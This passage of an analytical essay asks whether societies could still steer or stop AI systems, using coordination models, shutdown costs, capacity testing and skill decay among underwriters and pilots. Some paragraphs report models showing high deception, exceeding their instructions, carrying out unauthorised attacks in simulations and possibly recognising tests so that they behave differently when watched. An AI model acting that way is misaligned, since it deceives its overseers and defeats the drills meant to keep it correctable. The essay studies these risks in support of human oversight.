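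The second group lacks a second mover, but it could still stop through an agreement that takes effect only when all 100 companies have signed, provided that each could check on the rest. Once all had stopped, none would have a reason to restart, because even the most reluctant company needs only the other 99 to stop.

Replacing one company with a holdout does more lasting damage. If thresholds again run from 0 to 99, but a company that will never stop replaces the one with threshold 50, the first 50 companies stop as before. The company with threshold 51 sees only 50 others stop, so it carries on, as do all those after it. A voluntary agreement can't help, because any group that included the more reluctant companies would be one short of what its most reluctant member required. Unless somebody can compel the holdout or change the others' minds, at most half the industry can stop. Coordination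 would therefore let every company stop in the group without a second mover but not in the group with a holdout, even though each group differs from the original by only one company.

Real people don't always follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes join before their threshold is reached, or drop out after it. They drew groups of 100 people with an average threshold of 25 from a population in which outcomes are especially sensitive to chance. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When people erred slightly, all the groups did so within 25 rounds, because the occasional person who joined early filled the gaps between thresholds.

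This is encouraging for mass movements, and it may help explain why revolutions surprise people. It is less encouraging for AI companies or governments, because the effect was strong in groups of 1,000 but much weaker in groups of 10, whose outcomes remained hard to predict. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and a company is unlikely to shut down its main business on impulse. These results also come from simulations, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

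The model also shows how slow successful collective action can be. If Granovetter's 100 people looked around only once a week, the last would join nearly two years after the first. A society can be able to act together and still take too long to deal with a problem in time.

### Would people respond in time?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans wouldn't necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. One reason is that each remedy relies on a system that is under pressure too. For example, if voters ask the state to redistribute AI profits, a government that AI companies are already lobbying gains economic leverage over the people who depend on the payments. Another reason is that AI may let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it exerts any pressure. In Granovetter's model, where each person joins once enough others have, the state could stop unrest from spreading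 through a crowd of 100 by discouraging only the second person.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises forecasts like this one for describing feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out feedback that limits the harm. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America bargained over the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of machinery. The paper also predicts that countries will diverge, so a power lost in one might survive in another.

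This is a strong objection to any forecast in which people drift quietly into helplessness. It is weaker evidence that they could change course, because conflict shows that some people want change but not that they would win. The critique acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and it predicts that people who depend on the AI industry for their living will form a bloc to defend it.

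The two accounts may also describe different kinds of harm. Losing a job to a machine is painful and easy to explain, and it happens to many people in the same trade at once, so resistance is likely. A gradual shift in who gets credit has none of these features, so people are less likely to resist it. Societies may therefore respond vigorously to the visible effects of AI while the less visible ones continue. A government might even settle a strike over jobs by giving machines more of some other work.

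### When stopping costs too much

Even if a country can agree to stop using an AI system, and no court or parliament blocks the decision, stopping may be ruinous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to shut a system down, and physical access to it, yet find a shutdown increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. They think we should ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, rather than whether they have a nominal right to do so.

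A society can be able to do something even if doing it would have serious consequences. A shopkeeper who hands over the till at gunpoint could have refused, but it would be absurd to say that he controlled the money throughout. Saying that a country can switch off its lending systems is similarly misleading if we don't mention what would happen next.

Describing the outcome in full often clears up the confusion. The regulator may be able to turn the systems off, but not to turn them off and ensure that farmers can still buy seed in April. People have the second ability in mind when they call the regulator's power a safeguard. Similarly, a hospital that could disconnect its AI system only by leaving its patients without care has the power to disconnect it, but not the power to go back to treating patients without it.

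The cost of using a power also determines which harms it is worth using against. Suppose a suspension would cost the country 6 billion, and drift in farm lending costs it 1 billion a year. A sensible regulator will tolerate the drift if it would correct itself within five years, but a suspension is worth the money if the drift would last ten and the regulator can foresee this early enough. The power is therefore no use against harms that each cost less than 6 billion, however many there are, unless a single suspension could end several of them.

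This threshold can rise even if the statute doesn't change. As more businesses come to rely on instant credit and fewer people remember how to lend, the cost of a suspension may rise from 6 billion to 20 billion. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping independent fallback systems, human expertise and tested transition procedures, all of which lower that cost. Effective intervention, they add, also depends partly on whether people can observe what the systems are doing, find the source of a problem and isolate it. A regulator that can find the three systems responsible may not have to suspend the other 37.

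### Wants that the systems supply

The hardest problem is where the wish to change course would come from. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first, which Dahl had studied, is prevailing in an open conflict. The second is keeping an issue off the agenda so that no open conflict occurs. The third is shaping people's perceptions and preferences so that they have no grievance to raise. Lukes thought that institutions and the patterned behaviour of groups could have this third effect without any individual choosing it, so the idea is relevant to drift that nobody intends.

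Suppose most people in the lending country ask an AI adviser what to do with their lives, and the advisers have learned from data in which farms rarely get loans. They tell farmers' children that farming has no future. The children move to the city, fewer people apply for farm loans, and the banks record fewer refusals. If the public wanted more farm credit, the regulator would provide it within a month. But hardly anyone wants it, partly because of the AI systems' influence.

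This case differs from Lehrer's candy example because these people have no phobia and could change their minds tomorrow. It is also hard to say exactly what has gone wrong, since the advice might be correct and everyone's wants are shaped by something. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. Lukes compared what people want with their real interests, which invites Berlin's objection that somebody will claim to know those interests and overrule everyone else.

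*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, offers a more modest criterion. It holds that people can defer to an AI system without being disempowered, depending partly on whether deferring distorts their picture of reality or leaves them with value judgements that aren't authentically theirs. The first can happen without the second, since someone can act faithfully on their own values while badly mistaken about the facts. The farmer's daughter who leaves because she prefers the city has lost no power. But if she would have stayed had she known that farms in the next country get loans and do well, something has gone wrong, and we can say so without claiming to know her real interests.

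On the conditional analysis, the country with the persuasive advisers keeps its full capacity to steer, since it would still get whatever it tried to get. That seems too generous, because a society that can steer its systems perfectly may still go wrong if those systems distort the information it steers by. A defender of the capacity view can accept this and require that the people who are supposed to be steering have some way of learning how things are going that doesn't depend on the systems they steer. They could start with an independent survey of farmers.

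### Stating a capacity claim in full

To assess a claim that people could change course, we need to know who could do it, which outcome they could change, how they would change it, how long it would take and what they would have to give up. A complete claim about the lending country might look like this.

| Part of the claim | The regulator's version |
|---|---|
| Who | The regulator's board, with the finance minister's support and its own survey of borrowers |
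| Over which outcome | People decide at least nine in ten new loans, and farms and shops can still borrow |
| By what means | A suspension order that the courts have agreed not to delay, 3,000 underwriters on a standby register, and records that people can read |
| Within what time | 30 days from the order, in a recession as well as in a good year |
| At what cost | No more than 6 billion in lost and delayed business |

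A critic can check each entry. They could call the underwriters, ask a lawyer about injunctions, or dispute the 6 billion. An honest version would also estimate the chance of success in the years when the regulator would want to act. Changing one entry can reverse the verdict, so two people may disagree about whether the country still steers its credit because one has 30 days in mind and the other has three years.

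The claim that "humanity could stop if it wanted" leaves out who would decide, what they would stop, and how. Humanity isn't a body that can make decisions, so the claim has to name particular governments and companies. Stopping might mean halting the training of new systems, or it might mean removing existing ones from hospitals and banks, which would be far more expensive. The means would presumably be a treaty, with some way to detect cheating and deal with a holdout. The claim is worth arguing about once it includes these details, because without them it only describes what would happen if everybody agreed.

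## How to assess a capacity without using it in full

The regulator can specify every detail of its claim, including the 3,000 underwriters and the 30 days, and still be wrong. It could test the claim by suspending all 40 lending systems, but that may cost 6 billion, which is hard to justify when nothing seems wrong. Its other evidence must come from the ten years in which it has not used the capacity and from a range of cheaper tests.

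### What ten quiet years show

In the 1970s many observers thought that US regulatory agencies had escaped the control of Congress, which rarely held hearings about them and knew little about their work. Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that a Congress in firm control could leave the same record, because the more agencies fear its "club behind the door", the less often Congress has to use it. A controlled agency and a runaway one are then *observationally equivalent*, meaning that the visible record can't distinguish them.

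The regulator's ten years without using its power raise the same problem. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that the power is intact and that it lapsed before the ten years began. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of ten unused years if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the power would certainly have gone unused whether it was intact or lapsed, she multiplies both probabilities by 1, so the odds stay even no matter how many years the records cover.

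She gets a different answer if she thinks that a regulator with an intact power would have used it in 10 per cent of years. The chance of ten unused years in a row is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while a lapsed power is still certain to go unused:

P(intact, given no use) = (0.5 × 0.35) ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

A long period of non-use is evidence that the power has been lost if there were occasions to use it. The calculation treats the years as independent, but one crisis year can provide more evidence than ten ordinary ones. If farm credit collapsed in a particular year, and a regulator with an intact power would have stepped in with probability 0.8, the regulator's inaction in that year alone lowers the chance that its power is intact from 50 to 17 per cent.

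The analyst should also consider a regulator that could suspend the systems but never would. She might give equal odds to three cases: the power is intact and the regulator is willing to use it, the power is intact but the regulator is unwilling, or the power has lapsed. The ten years of non-use then reduce the chance that the regulator is both willing and able from 33 to 15 per cent, but reduce the chance that the power is intact only from 67 to 57 per cent. Non-use is therefore stronger evidence against standby control than against bare capacity.

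### When the controller wants something new

Weingast and Moran found a way to tell the two kinds of agency apart without waiting for Congress to intervene. They in effect applied Nagel's test, whether behaviour follows a change in what the controller wants, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. They measured what senators wanted using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings correctly predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters.

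From 1964 to 1976, when the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC was more liberal, a larger share of the agency's cases fell under newer consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, and a smaller share fell under an older law that protected small businesses. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and its average liberal rating fell from 57 to 26 in two years, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 senators attacked the FTC in hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations and a plan to restrict advertising to children. Weingast and Moran thought that new overseers were reversing what the old ones had asked for, though many people thought that Congress had finally caught a runaway agency.

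This test is clever, but a match between two sets of preferences doesn't prove that one side controls the other, because senators and FTC officials may both have been responding to the consumer movement. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, a later study, describes the wider debate about Congress's influence over agencies as unresolved after decades of research. Weingast and Moran also concluded that the committees in control may be quite unrepresentative of Congress, so even a successful test wouldn't show who is steering. Their full model and tests are in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983).

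An auditor in the lending country could look for a similar change. If a new board cared much more about farms than the old one, and farm lending rose soon afterwards although wheat prices were flat, that would be decent evidence that the regulator has some influence. But the test works only when successive boards disagree. It also measures everyday influence over cooperating banks, so it can't show whether anyone could replace the AI systems in 30 days.

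### Checking the parts

An inspector can check what the power depends on. The regulator needs the legal authority to suspend the AI systems and the information to see that something is wrong. The country needs people with the skill to judge loans, enough time to bring them in before borrowers run out of money, and a working way to lend without those systems. The banks and public bodies involved have to coordinate.

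*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI-controlled machines, identifies some of the same requirements. It says that human intervention offers limited protection if people detect a problem too late or lack the information, time or authority to act. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess their "reversibility capacity", meaning whether they could restore human decision-making. This capacity depends on keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate.

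Inspection is much better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. If no underwriters are left, the 30-day figure is false, however good the statute is. But if an inspector is 90 per cent sure that each of the six requirements is met, and the requirements are independent, the chance that all six are met is only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so the power is nearly as likely to fail as to work.

The parts may also fail to work together. All 40 banks might contract with the same agency for emergency staff, and that agency might have only 300 underwriters. Each contract would satisfy an inspector who visited one bank. The emergency paper records might be in order, but staff might only be able to find them by searching a database on the same servers as the lending system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns of both problems in machines, where backup components can share a hidden weakness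 and parts that pass their own tests can rely on incompatible assumptions. An inspector therefore has to follow one emergency from start to finish, asking at each step who else would need the same people and equipment that week.

### Calculating capacity from a model

A model can combine the parts, but someone has to decide what goes into it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, for instance, counts what people could achieve, but they say they have not investigated people's ability to influence what others can achieve, which is a large part of politics. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They write the gap as a subtraction but treat the formula as shorthand, because neither quantity has an agreed scale.

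Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else does, and *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

Suppose a bank's lending committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The bank gradually gives seats to AI systems.

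| Human members | AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each step replaces one person. The last step matters most because after it the humans can no longer decide anything by themselves, even if they all agree, while the AI systems can. A count of seats would show a steady decline in human seats but not this change in who can decide.

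But the calculation doesn't show whether members would vote together or who writes the agenda. The three humans in the third row can outvote the AI systems only if all three agree, which they might never do. Moon and Boudreaux use the term "agenda control" for cases where AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system rejects all farm applications before the committee meets, five human members could hold all ten coalitions and never consider one. An analyst could treat the system that draws up the shortlist as another member with a veto, but would first have to find out that the system matters.

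### Indicators and the missing index

Regular indicators take less work than a model and can reveal a trend. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US research organisation RAND, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI systems' authority is. These are worth recording, but a low override rate can reflect either a good system or careless reviewers, and a bank that knows the regulator is watching the rate can keep it up by reversing a few decisions that hardly matter.

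Measures of how much people use AI have a similar weakness. They don't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. A farmer who has an AI system draft her appeal against a refusal counts the same in these figures as a clerk who lets one write his decisions. The post suggests supplementing the figures with interviews and other social research.

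No published index measures a society's steering capacity. Moon and Boudreaux write that no widely accepted metrics exist even for the erosion of human decision-making. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, comes closest. It collects figures on AI systems' influence over important social functions, but a country where AI has a lot of influence could still have an excellent way of reversing it. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a compound measure of the power that companies and other groups have to shape AI. It could show whether the supplier of the banks' model was gaining power relative to the regulator, but it would not test what the regulator could do.

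Evidence about individuals doesn't show whether a society can still change its institutions either. *Who's in Charge?* found that the potential for disempowerment had become more common over time in AI assistant conversations that users had given feedback on, though it couldn't establish why. That finding concerns people's own beliefs, values and actions, and people could each think clearly about their lives even in a country that had no means of changing how its banks lend.

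### OpenAI's stop and a society's

Sometimes an outage, a strike or a product recall tests a capacity by accident. If the supplier of the banks' model had to withdraw it for a week because of a security flaw, the country would learn a great deal about how people cope without it, because nobody would have rehearsed and the borrowers would be real. But nobody chooses what an accident tests or how long the test lasts. A bank can get through a week by postponing decisions, but it could not get through a year that way.

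OpenAI provided two such trials in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

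OpenAI tested its model, disliked the results and gave up the launch just before its annual developer event. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users were promising to switch to its rival Anthropic. This is good evidence about OpenAI, and it counts against the assumption that no AI company would ever hold back a finished product for safety reasons.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about what a society could do. The managers of one company could make the decision alone. Nobody depended on the model, since it had never been on sale, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The stop was also short. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new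 Astra as OpenAI's model for customers' hardest projects. A country that suspended its lending systems would take away something people used every day, with no older version to fall back on.

Other companies had no obligation to follow. Jackson argues that Anthropic might want to take advantage of any delay, that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong incentives to press ahead, and that governments need a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If five companies each had a 90 per cent chance of stopping, and decided independently, all five would stop only 59 per cent of the time. The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, because each company that stops leaves more customers for those that don't.

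### A pandemic rehearsal

People can also arrange a small trial. In October 2016 the UK government rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus, with more than 950 participants from central and local government, the health service and other bodies. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. For example, local officials doubted that care homes and home-care services could look after all the patients who would be moved out of hospital to free beds.

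An inspector who read the hospitals' plan might well have approved it. The exercise revealed the problem without moving any patients, because it put the people who would send patients and the people who would receive them into the same emergency. But a coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Drills are better at exposing weaknesses in a plan than at showing that it will work, because the real emergency may differ from the one rehearsed.

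### The arithmetic of testing

Successful drills prove less than most people would expect. Suppose the regulator runs ten and they all succeed. If the true failure rate were 26 per cent, ten successes in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Statisticians therefore say that ten successes rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 26 per cent. (It is a coincidence that the Bayesian example gave the same number.) In general, after *n* successes and no failures, the upper limit is

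1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The regulator would need 59 straight successes to get the limit below 5 per cent. At one drill a year, that would take 59 years, and the early results would be useless by then. The formula also assumes that each drill is an independent trial of the same thing, under the conditions in which the regulator would actually use the power.

Assessors also have to decide how often to test a power, because one that worked last year may no longer work. Engineers have studied this problem in safety devices such as the valve that shuts off a chemical reactor. A *dormant failure* is a fault in a standby device that stays hidden until someone tests or needs the device. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and IEC 61511, the process-industry counterpart, call for periodic *proof tests* to find such faults. Both standards use the average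 probability of failure on demand to measure the reliability of a rarely used device.

Say that a device develops dormant failures at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still works *t* years after a test is e^(−λ*t*), so the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). This grows from zero just after one test to its highest value just before the next. Averaging it over the interval *T* between tests gives the device's average unavailability:

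U = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ (λ*T*)

When λ*T* is small, this is close to λ*T*/2, the approximation engineers commonly use. The approximation works because a fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. With λ at 5 per cent a year, the results are as follows.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Chance of having failed just before the next test |
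|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 5% |
| 5 years | 12% | 22% |
| 10 years | 21% | 39% |
| 20 years | 37% | 63% |

If nobody ever tests the power, the chance that it has failed reaches 63 per cent by year 20 and keeps rising. IEC 61508's lowest safety grade for rarely used devices requires an average probability of failure below 10 per cent. Testing every year would meet that requirement, but testing every ten years would miss it by a wide margin.

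The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that tests find every fault and cause none, and that repairs are immediate and complete. None of these assumptions is quite true of a regulator. A valve can be repaired in an afternoon, but replacing a lost generation of underwriters takes years, and one reorganisation might do more damage than a decade of gradual decline. The 5 per cent is also invented, since nobody knows how often public powers stop working unnoticed. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing test schedules, and it shows that anyone who trusts a power untested for 20 years needs to explain why its failure rate should be far below 5 per cent.

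### Why engineers disturb what they control

A regulator that never gives instructions can't learn from its own records how banks would respond to one. A simple model makes this clear:

*y* = *a* + *b* × *u*

Here *y* is the share of lending that goes to farms, *u* is how strongly the regulator presses for more, and *b* is how much the banks respond. If *u* has been zero for ten years, then *y* equals *a* whatever the value of *b*. The records give an excellent estimate of *a* but no information about *b*, which is what we need to know, because the regulator is powerless if *b* is zero.

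A single steady demand isn't enough either if banks respond over several months. Suppose this month's lending depends on the regulator's demands one, two and three months ago, with a different coefficient for each. If the demand never varies, one can estimate only the sum of the three coefficients from the records, and can't tell a quick response from a slow one. Control engineers therefore vary the input in an irregular pattern while they measure the output.

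Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* of order *n* if the square of any weighted sum of *n* successive values averages more than zero over a long record, unless all the weights are zero. A constant demand fails at order 2, because this month's value minus last month's is always zero. A power that nobody uses fails at order 1. Engineers need order 3 to separate the three coefficients, assuming they already know how much the banks would lend without pressure.

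Records can mislead even when the controller is active. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of a house with a good thermostat. The furnace burns more fuel on cold days and keeps the room at the same temperature, so someone who compared fuel use with room temperature would find no relationship and might conclude that the furnace has no effect. Similarly, a flat record of farm lending could come from a regulator that corrects every dip, or from a regulator with no influence in a country where farm lending never varies. To tell the two apart, someone has to change the regulator's target, or its pressure on the banks, for reasons unrelated to movements in farm lending.

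This gives defenders of the exercise view a better argument than most in the philosophical literature. People who want to know that they can steer have to steer a little occasionally, though the disturbance can be small. A regulator could ask a few randomly chosen banks to raise farm lending by 2 per cent for three months and compare them with the others. It would learn how banks respond to mild pressure, but it could not safely infer how they would respond to a suspension.

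### What drills leave out

Most drills are easier than the emergency they simulate. The staff know the date and have read the plan that morning, and a bank can put its three best underwriters on duty. Drills also avoid the court challenges that 40 legal departments would bring against a real suspension. They tend to take place in calm years, when attempts are more likely to succeed.

Scale is harder to test. The standby register has 3,000 underwriters, or 75 for each of the 40 banks. A drill at two banks could draw on 300 for each and go well, and customers who didn't want to wait could borrow from one of the other 38. Neither would be possible if all 40 banks stopped together. More drills of the same size would produce more successes without testing that case.

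These gaps matter even if the regulator tests every year. If its drills can detect only 70 per cent of the faults that develop, the other 30 per cent go unrepaired and accumulate. Over 20 years, the capacity would be unavailable about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent if the drills detected every fault. The regulator would do better to find out what its drills miss than to run them twice as often.

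Institutions can also fail in ways that a technical test doesn't cover. A reply to the LessWrong post on measuring disempowerment points out that tests of human oversight focus on failures that are expected and easy to stage. An official might respond too slowly, or might spot a problem correctly but do nothing for fear of liability, which a drill wouldn't reveal because the official faces no liability in it.

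AI systems may also notice that they are being tested. Jackson describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks and often appeared to know that the situation wasn't real. The institute's Robert Kirk still found this concerning, because the model was uncertain and also attacked targets that it had said were real. Those simulations revealed bad behaviour, but a drill could miss it, because an AI agent that recognised the rehearsal might hand over its work smoothly and then behave differently in a real suspension. A successful drill is therefore weaker evidence if the system being replaced could recognise it as a drill. There is no evidence that lending systems behave differently in drills, and a simple scoring model couldn't.

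### A test plan for the lending regulator

The regulator could combine these methods so that each covers some of what the others miss.

| Test | How often | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced calls to 200 people on the standby register | Every six months | Whether underwriters exist and could start within a week | Whether they would come, and still lend well |
| A simulated fall in one valley's lending, slipped into the supervisors' data | Yearly, on a secret date | Whether anybody notices slow drift | Whether the board would act on it |
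| A mock court hearing, with lawyers paid to win for the banks | Every two years | Legal authority and speed | What a real judge would decide |
| A five-day suspension at two banks drawn by lot, with a day's notice | Every quarter | Readable records, skills and working alternatives | Whether all the banks could do it together |
| A month's suspension at every bank in one region | Every three years | Coordination and competition for staff | A national suspension in a recession |

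The phone calls take little effort and could show that the regulator has far fewer available underwriters than it assumes. If 140 of the 200 people called could start within a week, the regulator has roughly 2,100 underwriters, give or take about 200, rather than 3,000. The simulated fall is the only test aimed directly at drift that nobody intends. It has to be slow enough to be realistic, and someone outside the supervisory team must be ready to reveal the simulation before anyone penalises a bank for the simulated decline.

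Drawing banks by lot stops them from volunteering only when they are ready. At two banks a quarter, without repeats, the regulator would reach all 40 in five years. If every suspension succeeded, the failure rate for suspensions at a single bank would be below about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the banks are similar and their results independent. These results would not show whether a national suspension would work, so the regional test matters more than its low frequency suggests. In that test, a region with a tenth of the country's lending should get only 300 of the 3,000 underwriters, and its banks should not be able to send customers elsewhere.

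If the 6 billion cost of a full suspension were spread evenly over 40 banks and 30 days, each two-bank drill would cost about 50 million and a year of drills 200 million. The true figure is probably lower, because most customers could wait five days or go to another bank. On the same assumption, the regional test would cost up to 600 million. Farmers there could fairly object to bearing the burden of a national safeguard, so the government would have to compensate them.

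The board should decide in advance how it will respond if a bank fails. If the underwriters can't read one bank's records, the regulator could require all 40 banks to keep readable records and test again within three months. The board should also treat a pass as expired after any major change. If a bank passed in March and installed a new lending model in June, its pass shows only that its staff could replace the old model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about robots, where evidence from one configuration may not hold for another.

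## How unused skills fade in people

The phone calls in the regulator's test plan would show how many underwriters could start within a week, but not whether they can still tell a sound farm from a failing one. Many of them haven't decided on a loan in ten years. If skills like theirs fade quickly, the country loses steering capacity by not using it.

### Hard cases without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operators mostly watch the machine, but have to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of their old job, and they no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for it.

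An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored for years may have become a beginner again. Such a person will also struggle to interpret an odd reading, which could mean that the plant is faulty or that the last adjustment was wrong. Similarly, if an underwriter came back during a suspension and many of her first farm loans fell into arrears, she wouldn't know whether to blame the harvest or her own judgement.

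Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge's example was a subject the reader had once passed an exam in and never thought about since. She also doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The automated plants of the early 1980s still had operators who had learned by hand, and she reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations wouldn't have. After ten years of automated lending, the country with 40 banks may also be relying on staff who learned the work before it was automated.

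The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in. The argument is persuasive, but Bainbridge didn't measure how fast skills fade, and that rate matters a great deal to a regulator with a 30-day deadline.

### How fast skills fade

The best-known estimate of how unused skills fade is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises their figures. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing. After a year or more without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person then did worse than about 92 per cent of the group had done when training ended.

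Performance fell more on mainly mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on mainly physical ones (0.75). It also fell more when researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than when they scored speed (0.33).

The estimate for long gaps is shaky because only 2 per cent of the results, or roughly four, came from gaps of more than a year, while about half came from gaps of a week or less. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), which covered only training relevant to organisations, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

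Tatel's own meta-analysis has far more data, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, but covers only skills that involve bodily movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), apparently the published version of this work, estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. People who return to a task may therefore work at close to their old pace but make many more mistakes. However, part of the difference between accuracy and speed could come from how people approached the test, because they can go faster by being less careful.

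These rates can't be applied directly to underwriters. Judging a loan involves no skilled movement, so the ability probably fades faster if mental skills do decay more quickly than physical ones. But many skill-decay studies test people soon after they learn a skill, whereas an underwriter may have had 20 years of practice. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in which training beyond the point of competence moderately improved retention, although Arthur and colleagues found little evidence of this.

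In some of the earliest studies of relearning, psychologists used themselves as subjects. People in these studies usually did worse at first than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then practised for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. An experimenter in another typing study retook the test after 25 years and again after 50, when over 80 years old.

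Studies of one or two enthusiasts are too small to show how much faster relearning is. But if the pattern holds for lending, a former underwriter and a new recruit might both do badly on the first day of a suspension, and only the former underwriter would be much use by the thirtieth. A surprise test on the first day would then understate how useful the standby register is.

### Pilots who still fly every week

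Unlike the subjects of these studies, most people who supervise automation are still working. Airline pilots are regularly in the cockpit, but computers do much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects pilots' skills. They had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with different amounts of automation.

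The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both off. When the pilots had to fly that way on arrival at the airport, they strayed from 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2 per cent under full automation, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flying requires. Without the flight computer, they had to keep track of where they were and work out what came next. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one finished the exercise without any of the navigation errors the researchers were grading.

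Casner and colleagues also turned off the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always said that something looked wrong, but many didn't investigate further. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had another working altimeter. When blocked sensors made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. If underwriters or supervisors lose their skills in the same way, they may notice that the lending figures look odd but be unable to find out why.

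The study can't show how much of this the pilots had forgotten, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks before they got used to automation. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The copilot was working for the researchers and offered no advice, so a real crew would probably have caught more of the errors. But an older experiment with a baseline supports the general pattern. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The trainees' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

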